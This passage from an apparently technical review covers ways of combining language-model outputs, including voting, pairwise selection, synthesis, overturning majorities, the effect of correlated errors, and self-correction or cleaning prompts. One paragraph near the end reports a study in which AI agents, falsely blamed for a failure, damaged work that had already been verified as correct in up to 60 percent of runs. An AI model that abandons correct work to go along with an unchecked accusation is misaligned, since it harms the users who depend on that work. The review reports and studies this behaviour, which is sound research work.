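Another option is to have a model read all the outputs and select one. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a method called universal self-consistency, in which the model is told to choose the most coherent output. This works for any kind of text, but the selection call can make the same mistakes as the calls that generated the outputs.

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared a model's top-ranked candidate with a majority vote on the same sets of candidates. When correct candidates were present but in the minority, the ranking did better on 54.5 percent of questions and worse on 24.5 percent. When correct candidates were in the majority, the ranking did better on 8.7 percent of questions and worse on 17.6 percent. Selection by a model therefore helps most on tasks where the majority is often wrong,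 and it lowers accuracy somewhat on other tasks.

The selecting model can score each candidate separately or compare candidates in pairs. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that separate scores often fail to distinguish good candidates from bad ones. On one programming problem, the model gave 12 of 16 solutions the top score of ten, and the one it selected was too slow to pass. Comparing two solutions side by side is easier, but comparing every pair among 16 solutions takes 120 comparisons.

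V1 reduces the number of comparisons by running a tournament. In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from one to ten. V1 weights the result by the difference between the ratings divided by nine, with a small minimum so that close results still count. A solution's score is its weighted share of wins. If it beats one rival by 9 to 2 and loses to another by 6 to 5, the weights are 7/9 and 1/9 and its score is 0.875, whereas a simple count of wins would give 0.5. V1 first compares every solution with a few others, then uses the remaining comparisons on solutions with similar scores, where the order is most uncertain.

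GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 solutions to each problem in CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. Its selected solution was correct 66.1 percent of the time with separate scores and 73.3 percent with V1. Pairwise comparison also did better when both methods had the same budget of 64 calls, including those that wrote the solutions. A small Qwen model then averaged about 45 percent on programming tests with pairwise comparison and about 33 percent with separate scores. On 300 real software faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 33.3 percent when it compared its eight candidate repairs in pairs, 28.3 percent when it scored them separately and 26.3 percent when it used the first.

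In the running example, pairwise comparison could replace the arbitrary choice of which explanation to send on after the vote. If the weighted vote picks "unsupported", there are four explanations to choose from, which make six pairs. Comparing every pair would increase the number of calls in the pipeline from 12 to 18.

### Letting a model write a synthesis

A model can also read all the outputs and write a new one. Unlike selection, this can produce a correct answer when every input is wrong, for example by combining the correct first half of one solution with the correct second half of another. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the new output was right when every input was wrong on about 1 percent of questions. It disagreed with the majority vote on 5 to 7 percent of questions and was right in 82 to 86 percent of those cases.

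Rescues are more common when the model has outside evidence, such as test results. In DIANOIA, three calls write programs, the system runs them, other calls review the results, and a final call uses all of this to write and retest an answer. On MBPP, 5.5 percent of its correct programs came after all three first attempts had failed. With a newer Qwen model, DIANOIA raised accuracy from 78.4 to 88.8 percent, while choosing the best of three attempts with the same tests reached 83.2 percent. DIANOIA used almost ten times as many tokens as a single answer. The tram pipeline has no test to run, so a synthesis there would have to rely on the document and the nine outputs.

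A synthesis can also be wrong when most of its inputs are right, because the model writes a new answer and can make a new mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that read the reasoning of several others and then solved the problem itself. On GSM8K problems where the majority was already right, it was right only 76.9 percent of the time. Repeating the synthesis can make matters worse. When Singh and colleagues combined solutions over several rounds, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate fell from round to round.

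### Overturning the majority

The majority is sometimes wrong, so a designer might want to overrule it in selected cases. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies answer 1,754 questions and then debate them for two rounds. The models ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, or 25.5 percent. Overturning only those 175 decisions would have raised accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 percent.

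It is hard to know which decisions to overturn. Each wrong reversal cancels out a right one, so a method helps only if more than half of its reversals are right.

| Method | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Simple statistical classifier | 24 | 12 | +0.68 |
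| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

Minority Sentinel, a small program based on decision trees, uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often the other models endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority kept to its position. As a judge, GPT-4o found more of the correct minorities than Minority Sentinel did, but it also overturned many correct majorities. He and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o having the same blind spots as the models it was judging. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one might do better.

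The gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose each question set's cut-off using the same predictions they used to report the result. With one cut-off for all sets, the gain was 1.08 points. Training the method also requires hundreds of splits with known answers. The debate takes nine calls per question, and a split requires one more call to GPT-4o to assess the reasoning. Leaving out the features from that call reduced the gain to 1.43 points.

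The auditing method of Yang, Li and colleagues examines the reasoning itself. A program divides each model's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that branches wherever the models diverge. At each branch, an auditor model receives the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, then chooses the better-supported side. In the tram example, the tree might branch where four calls mention the parking charge and five do not, and the auditor would only have to judge whether that passage matters.

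Auditing was on average about three points more accurate than majority voting across four question sets and four ways of organizing the models. A model that judged the complete reasoning did roughly as well as the vote. On GSM8K, when only a minority had the right answer, auditing found it in 65.4 percent of cases and the judge in 6.7 percent. When the majority had the right answer, auditing kept it in 97.3 percent of cases. Beyond the tokens for the original answers, auditing used 973 tokens per question and the judge used 1,762, while voting used none.

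Part of the improvement may come from training, since the researchers also trained the auditor on examples in which the more popular side was not always right. The benefit was smaller for stronger models. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, for which majority voting was already right more than 92 percent of the time.

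## Why more votes stop helping

The usual argument for adding votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every voter is right with the same probability p, and voters make mistakes independently. If p is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as voters are added. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero.

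A majority of nine is right if at least five of the votes are right, which happens with probability

Σ C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k),

where the sum runs from k = 5 to k = 9 and C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick the k votes that are right. If each vote is right 70 percent of the time, the sum comes to 90 percent.

| Accuracy of one vote | 3 votes | 9 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
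| 70% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% | 15.4% |

A majority vote needs a lot of voters to be reliable when each is only slightly better than a coin toss. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, puts the chance of a wrong majority among n voters at no more than e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²), where p is the chance that each voter is right. By this formula, about 58 votes guarantee 99 percent accuracy when each is right 70 percent of the time, but about 920 are needed when each is right 55 percent of the time.

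Language models do not meet the theorem's assumptions. A model's probability of being right varies with the difficulty of the question, and different calls tend to be wrong on the same questions.

### Easy and hard questions

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) worked out how a vote behaves when a test mixes easy and hard questions. They call a question easy if a vote over unlimited calls would give the right answer, and hard if it would give a wrong one. With two possible answers, a question is easy when a single call is right more than half the time.

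Their result follows from what two extra votes can change. Suppose K votes are in, where K is odd. Two more votes can reverse the result only if one answer leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other answer. Write m for (K + 1)/2, the number of votes the leading answer then has. The chance that the result turns from right to wrong is

C(K, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(m + 1),

and the chance that it turns from wrong to right is

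C(K, m) × p^(m + 1) × (1 − p)^m.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain in accuracy from the two extra votes:

C(K, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1).

The last factor is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones, so each extra pair of votes helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones. Both effects shrink as votes accumulate, and they shrink faster the further p is from one half, because p(1 − p) is then smaller.

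Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly with probability 0.9 and the other 40 percent with probability 0.4.

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 70.6% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 66.2% |
| Unlimited | 100.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |

Going from one vote to three gains 4.3 points on the easy questions and loses 1.9 on the hard ones, both as a share of the whole test. Going from three to five gains only 1.2 points on the easy questions and loses 1.4 on the hard ones. By then the vote gets nearly all the easy questions right, so more votes can add little there, but they can still lower accuracy a lot on the hard questions. At nine votes, the number in the running example, the vote costs nine times as much as a single call and is 0.6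 points more accurate.

A theorem in the paper predicts the shape of this curve from the share of easy questions, but it has the direction wrong. It implies that accuracy in the example should rise with every added vote. The last part of the proof wrongly treats p(1 − p) as larger for the easy questions whenever the two probabilities add up to more than one. Here they add up to 1.3, but p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones. The formula for the gain is correct, so a designer can calculate from that instead.

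Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise as votes are added. If each vote has a 0.6 probability of being correct on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, accuracy falls from 35.0 percent with one vote to 33.8 percent with three, then climbs towards 50 percent. Comparing one vote with three would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of using 25.

When a question has more than two possible answers, it is hard if the model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one. Chen and colleagues found examples in AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check with four possible verdicts. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on one claim in 67 percent of calls, so adding calls made the vote more likely to be right. On another claim, adding calls made the vote more likely to be wrong, because the model gave the right verdict in 34 percent of calls and one particular wrong verdict in 56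 percent. Accuracy on the whole set rose and then fell as calls were added, even when another call screened out doubtful answers before the vote. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any model for which some questions are hard in this sense. It may also explain why DIANOIA's vote did worse than a single answer on AIME-2025.

Newer experiments show that voting can gain little. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters each, using up to 30 calls per question. The table gives averages over the models.

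| Test | One call | Vote over 5 calls | At least one of 30 calls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.3% | 34.1% | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 18.7% | 28.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 31.3% | 47.1% |

The right answer appeared more often as the number of calls grew, but it rarely became the most common one. The prompts required the models to answer before explaining, which accounts for the low scores and probably some of the small gains. In the 2022 self-consistency experiments, where each sample reasoned before answering, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K by almost 18 points.

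### Shared errors and the effective number of votes

If two calls are each wrong on 30 percent of questions, both are wrong on 9 percent when their errors are independent and on 30 percent when they always fail together. The error correlation, r, measures where the actual figure lies between these two. At r = 0.39, for example, both calls are wrong on about 17 percent of questions.

The effect on a vote comes from the share of the n votes that are right. When votes are independent, the variance of this share, which measures how much it fluctuates, is p(1 − p)/n. When every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. A smaller group of independent votes would have the same variance, and the size of that group is the effective number of votes:

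n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

However large n becomes, this number stays below 1/r.

| Error correlation | 9 calls are worth | 30 calls are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 30.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Repeated calls to one model with the same prompt do not influence one another, so their errors are correlated only because some questions are harder for the model than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič explain that r then equals the variance of p across questions divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average accuracy. In the example with 60 percent easy questions, the variance is 0.06 and p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.21, so r is 0.29 and nine calls are equivalent to 2.7 independent votes.

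The effective number of 2.7 describes how much the share of right votes fluctuates, not how accurate the vote is. The result of the vote depends only on whether that share is above one half. Aksu shows that with unlimited votes, the majority is wrong on exactly those questions where the voters' shared circumstances push each voter's chance of being right below one half. These hard questions permanently limit the vote's accuracy, whereas correlation alone slows its improvement. For example, if each voter has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.6 chance on the other half, r is 0.12 and the effective number never exceeds about eight, however many calls are made. The majority still becomes almost perfect with enough calls, because the chance is above one half on every question.

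*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured the effective number of independent votes for nine models from seven companies. On the 1,000 MNLI items, where the majority label from 100 people counted as correct, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, with a 95 percent interval of 2.07 to 2.31. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

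Unanimity was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9 percent of them. On the other 29, they all chose the same wrong label, which nine independent models of the same quality would almost never do.

If the models' errors had been independent, voting should have reached about 94 percent accuracy, given the accuracy of each model. The actual vote reached 72.0 percent, almost the same as the best single model.

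| Test | Vote of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researcher picked the best one using the same items on which it was compared with the panel. That advantage cannot explain a 6.5-point lead on 1,000 SNLI items. Most of the panel's value also came from its first few members. Five models were worth 1.96 votes on average, and the last four added only 0.22.

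Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the accuracy of the vote to 69.2 percent. Each change applied to all nine models at once, so the experiment did not test giving every call a different prompt.

Using models from different companies also did little to make their errors independent. Two models from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

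Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most of the 100 people read differently. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

### When every member is wrong

A vote can only return an answer that one of its members gave. The same is true of weighted votes, a model that picks the best candidate, and a router, which is a program that decides which model should answer each question. If all members are wrong on the same 5 percent of questions, none of these methods can be right more than 95 percent of the time. This limit doesn't apply to a model that writes a new answer by combining the members' answers, but such a model rarely finds the right answer when all of its inputs are wrong.

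Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (a different Chen from the 2024 study), points out that people usually report the average correlation between pairs of models, and proves that with three or more members it does not determine the all-wrong rate. A small example shows why. Suppose three members answer 100 questions. Each is wrong on 30 of them, and any two are wrong together on 10, so every pair has a correlation of 0.05. At least two different patterns fit these numbers:

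| Members wrong | Questions in pattern A | Questions in pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 |
| One | 60 | 30 |
| Two | 0 | 30 |
| All three | 10 | 0 |

In pattern A, the all-wrong rate is 10 percent and a majority vote is right on 90 questions, the most any selection rule could achieve. In pattern B, the all-wrong rate is zero, but the vote is right on only 70 questions. A perfect judge could therefore improve on the vote by 30 points in pattern B and by nothing in pattern A. A designer who knows only the correlations between pairs cannot tell which pattern the pipeline follows.

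Chen measured the all-wrong rate with models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Chen tested 67 models on the two sets of mathematics problems, 18 on the programming problems, and 52 on the multiple-choice version of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Questions | All models wrong | All-wrong rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
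| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% (0–3%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, written answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

On MATH-500, the best single model was right 83.6 percent of the time, and at least one model was right on 94.8 percent of questions, so a perfect selection rule could have gained 11.2 points. All the models were wrong on the other 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation predicted only 2.1 percent. The measured rate was about 2.5 times as high, with a 90 percent interval of 1.7 to 3.4 times. The intervals are wide because the counts are small. Using the separate correlation of every pair raised the prediction only to 2.3 percent. There was no such gap for two models, but it grew as more models were added. Chen attributes the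 gap to a few questions that all the models get wrong, which correlations between pairs do not capture.

The all-wrong rate depends on the answer format. On GPQA-Diamond, every model got the same 10 questions wrong when the models had to write their own answers. No question defeated all of them in the multiple-choice version, partly because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it. If 52 models picked at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a question is less than one in a million. A zero all-wrong rate on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well a selection rule could do, because no rule can pick out a lucky guess. This applies even more to a verdict with two options, like the one on the tram claim, since nine verdicts picked by coin toss would include at least one right one 99.8 percent of the time. The all-wrong rate is more informative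 for outputs with many possible values, such as the reported fall in traffic.

Actual selection rules fell far short of the ceiling in Chen's tests. In a smaller pool of 15 models, on a mix of easier questions, the best of four routers captured about 9 percent of the possible gain, and the interval around that figure included zero. Another router, GPT-5-mini, received each question with a summary of every model's strengths and chose the same model every time.

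Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where they put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the 90.5 percent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

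Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75 percent accuracy, so the vote beat the average model by almost ten points, and it was more accurate than 11 of the 15. It lost to the best model partly because every model had an equal vote, including two that scored below 60 percent. The vote would have been a reasonable choice for a designer who had no checked cases and didn't know which model was best.

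The questions can also inflate an all-wrong rate. Of the five that all 15 models missed, one referred to a document the models had not received, another was ambiguous, and a third depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. A designer should read the cases that every model missed before treating an all-wrong rate as a limit of the models.

### One model or several

Calls to the same model share far more of their errors than calls to different models. The clearest measurement comes from Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people in a city drink in a year. Averaging should work well here because the answers are numbers, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529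 such questions from 15 open models.

Each error, measured in powers of ten, is the sum of the model's average error on the question, which all its calls share, and the single call's deviation from that average. If the true value is a million and a model's answers scatter around 100,000, averaging more of them only brings the result closer to 100,000. For the typical model, the shared average error made up 90.6 percent of the variance in the errors.

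| Calls | Error correlation | 30 calls are worth |
|---|---|---|
| To the same model | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| To different models | 0.591 | 1.65 |

Averaging 30 calls to one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent, and by 5.4 percent at best. If the same answers had scattered around the true value, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent. All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below a certain point, typically about two million, and underestimate those above it, but this tendency explained only about a sixth of the shared error.

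Changing how much the calls disagreed did little to improve accuracy. In tests with four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the spread of the answers more than fourfold but changed the error of a ten-call average by at most about 1 percent. When five calls were given one another's answers to revise over three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93 percent but the error they shared stayed the same, so their final agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

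A team mixing the five models with the most similar accuracy had an error 6.6 percent lower than the average error of teams that each used only one of those models. But it did not reliably beat a team made up entirely of its best member, and none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of the most accurate model. The error of five-model mixtures depended almost entirely on the members' average accuracy and hardly at all on how correlated the members were.

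One test that closely resembled a prompt ensemble made five calls to different models, each with its own template for breaking down the problem. The error was 4.6 percent lower than with a shared prompt, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six kinds of prompt.

These experiments used models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and extended reasoning turned off, so larger reasoning models may behave differently. Fermi questions also depend heavily on what a model learned in training, while the evidence about the tram line is in the document. On a set of only 15 questions about counting objects in containers, where answers varied more from call to call, averaging 30 calls reduced one model's error by 21.7 percent. Errors can even be almost independent across calls to one model when each call performs only a tiny step, as in MAKER,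 a system that uses voting on every step of a very long puzzle.

The nine calls in the running example go to one model but use different prompts, so the correlation between their errors probably lies between the two cases in the table. The designer can estimate it by running all nine prompts on a few hundred checked claims and counting how often each pair is wrong together.

### Choosing members that fail differently

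If shared errors are the problem, an obvious remedy is to choose members whose errors overlap less. How much this can help depends on how often the members are wrong to begin with. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models that judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept shares q₁ and q₂ of these claims, they both accept the same false claim with probability

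q₁q₂ + r × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They will both accept the same 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, but so does keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to about 17 percent. Replacing a model with one that is more independent but slightly less accurate can therefore leave the rate of shared errors unchanged.

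This is roughly what happened in their experiments with 15 open models, where a simple classifier read each model's judgment from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type of classifier, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, even though the correlation again fell.

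Chen also found that models need to be similarly accurate for combining them to help. Among all 455 groups of three from the pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because weak members could outvote a strong one. When the members were similarly accurate, combining three answers from different models beat combining three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average, and it did better in all 60 splits of the data. The correlation in errors was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between samples from the best one. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

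The best evidence for choosing members by diversity comes from Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how differently 38 models write by comparing the models' replies to 100 open-ended chat prompts. Compression programs shorten text by exploiting repeated patterns, so compressing two replies together saves more space when their structure is similar. Tieman and Markou used the space saved as a measure of similarity, after removing the part that the replies' length and characters would explain.

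Pairs of models that differed more by this structural measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 (95 percent interval −0.31 to −0.12) after accounting for the models' accuracy and for differences in what their replies meant. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the structural measure was held fixed.

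They then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with equally capable groups. A group gave an answer only if at least three of its five models voted for it.

| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Equally capable groups | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 | +0.84 (+0.10 to +1.57) |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 | −1.26 (−2.17 to −0.35) |

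Choosing for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten. Additional correct answers made up about two-thirds of that reduction, and questions on which no answer got three votes made up the rest. When four votes out of five were required, the diverse groups answered fewer questions, and their answers were right about as often as those of the other groups.

This method compares how the models write without needing checked answers, so a designer can use it before collecting any labels. But Tieman and Markou compared diverse groups with other groups, and did not test whether the diverse groups beat the best single model. They also chose among different models rather than among prompts to one model. Nine prompts to one model may produce replies that differ in structure but all miss the same parking charge, so a designer would have to check separately whether the measure works for choosing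 prompts.

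## Cleaning prompts and when they do harm

After the vote, the chosen output goes through three cleaning prompts, each of which can correct an error or introduce one. A cleaning prompt's recovery rate is the share of wrong inputs that it corrects, and its harm rate is the share of correct inputs that it makes wrong.

### What cleaning prompts do

| Job | Example from the tram pipeline | What the model can compare the output with |
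|---|---|---|
| Repairing the format | Turning "I would call this unsupported" into the one-word verdict that another program expects | The required format |
| Checking facts | Correcting "traffic fell 18 percent" to "8 percent" | The transport report |
| Removing contradictions | Changing an explanation that credits the tram when the verdict is "unsupported" | Other parts of the output |
| Enforcing a rule | Adding a quotation because every verdict must have one | The rule |
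| Rewriting for style | Replacing jargon with plain words | Nothing definite |

A cleaning prompt can fix the problem it targets and still cause damage elsewhere. For example, a prompt that replaces jargon might change "traffic fell after the line opened" to "the line cut traffic", which adds a causal claim. Designers should therefore measure recovery and harm separately for the verdict, the quotations and the format.

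The fact-checking prompt includes the report, so the model can find the correct figure. If the harness sent only the output, the model could judge whether 18 percent is plausible, but it could not check that number against the report's figure of 8 percent. Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cleaning without the report, where a model reconsiders its answer without a document, a test result or any other new evidence.

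Ordinary code can do some of the checking, such as testing whether a quotation appears word for word in the report or whether an output has the required format. Repairing the errors it finds is harder. MAKER, the puzzle-solving system, discards malformed outputs instead of repairing them. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks with an average of seven kinds of constraint each, such as a limit on the number of tool calls or the length of the answer. A program checked every step and reported any violations to the model. The models still often failed to correct them, and none completed more than 20 percent of the tasks while keeping to every constraint.

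### The break-even rule

Suppose a share a of the inputs to a cleaning prompt are right, the recovery rate is r and the harm rate is h. The prompt makes (1 − a) × r of all cases right and a × h of them wrong, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h.

If 90 out of 100 answers are right, a cleaning prompt with a recovery rate of 30 percent and a harm rate of 5 percent fixes three answers and breaks 4.5 on average. The prompt is six times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one, but accuracy still falls from 90 to 88.5 percent because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

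| Accuracy before cleaning | Highest harm rate at which a 30% recovery rate breaks even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30.0% |
| 70% | 12.9% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

If the rates stay the same, three such steps in a row lower accuracy from 90 to 86.9 percent, and further steps bring it closer and closer to

r / (r + h),

which is about 86 percent here. This is also the break-even point: the prompt improves inputs that are less accurate than this and damages inputs that are more accurate. In practice the rates probably change from step to step. Errors that survive one pass tend to be harder to fix, and answers that stay right may be harder to break. The three prompts in the running example also do different jobs, so the calculation shows what happens when a designer repeats one kind of cleaning.

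The rule gives equal weight to fixing a wrong answer and breaking a right one. If breaking a right answer is twice as bad as leaving a wrong one, the harm term doubles, and the highest acceptable harm rate at 90 percent accuracy falls from 3.3 to 1.7 percent.

### Asking a model to reconsider

Several well-known methods for having a model improve its own answers date from 2023. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes feedback on its answer and revises it, and can repeat the cycle. In Chain-of-Verification, by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the model writes questions that test its answer and then answers them. But in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues found that models tended to do worse on reasoning tasks when they revised their answers without outside feedback, and that a vote among replies could beat self-correction when both used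 the same number of replies.

Later experiments support much of this warning. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, applied one round of Self-Refine to four models on five reasoning tasks:

| Model | Average accuracy before | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% |

In Game of 24, one of the tasks, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The results closely follow the break-even rule. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each corrected a third of their wrong answers. GPT-4o changed 65 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 45 percent for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's accuracy still rose from 17 to 34 percent because it had few right answers to lose, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85 to 52 percent.

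Wan and colleagues' own method did better. The model first describes the problem in general terms, listing its variables and constraints, then uses this description to write a new solution. Average accuracy rose for all four models, from 34 to 51 percent for GPT-4o and from 69 to 72 percent for DeepSeek-R1. A second pass without outside evidence can therefore help, at least when the model works through the problem again instead of criticizing its answer.

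*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared first and revised answers from 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K. On Corr2Cause, which tests whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim, it lowered accuracy for 9 of 26. Some changes were large. Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model, fell from 91.4 to 30.5 percent on BoolQ, while Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1 to 83.7 percent on Corr2Cause.

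Some of the gains on Corr2Cause may be misleading. Three models started at exactly 84.77 percent, which suggests they gave the same answer to every question. A revision that merely pushed a model towards that answer would raise its score without improving its reasoning.

Zhang also counted how many answers changed in each direction for a few models:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change (points) |
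|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |

On BoolQ, OLMo recovered a smaller share of its errors than Llama-3.1-70B did, but it gained accuracy because it rarely changed a right answer.

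Zhang found complete paired records for only two of the 82 combinations of model and test, and took the rest of the results from saved summaries. The runs also differed in how they prompted the models and read their answers. The starting accuracies on GSM8K are suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7 percent, but in Yang and colleagues' auditing experiments, a vote among answers from a Qwen model of the same size was right more than 92 percent of the time. Some of the large gains may therefore come from giving the model a second chance to produce a readable answer.

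### How the instruction affects the result

The wording of a cleaning prompt can make a model more or less likely to change its answer. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reconsidering the same first answers on BoolQ. One was neutral and asked for a quick check, two encouraged the models to keep their answers, and two encouraged them to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five instructions, but it fell least with the neutral one. The instructions to switch led to more additional errors than additional corrections.

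A very cautious instruction can make a cleaning step useless. In one GSM8K run, the model had to reply "KEEP" or "CHANGE", and the harness kept the old answer unless it received a valid change. The step required a second call for every question but changed none of OLMo-3-7B's answers, so the number of right answers stayed at 533.

A prompt such as "Find and fix the errors in this explanation" implies that there are errors. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a stronger version of this suggestion on 14 recent models working as agents in Claude Code. After an agent's work had been verified as correct, the agent received a message falsely blaming it for a later failure. The agent could not check the accusation, so it should have kept the work and asked for evidence. False accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60 percent of runs. Cleaning prompts are usually less insistent,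 but they should still include a statement that the input may already be correct and can be returned unchanged.

### Format repair and changed answers

If a program cannot find the answer in a model's reply, most tests count the reply as wrong. A second reply that states the same answer in a readable form then looks like a correction. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated this effect from real changes of answer by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

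total change = content change + format recovery − format loss.

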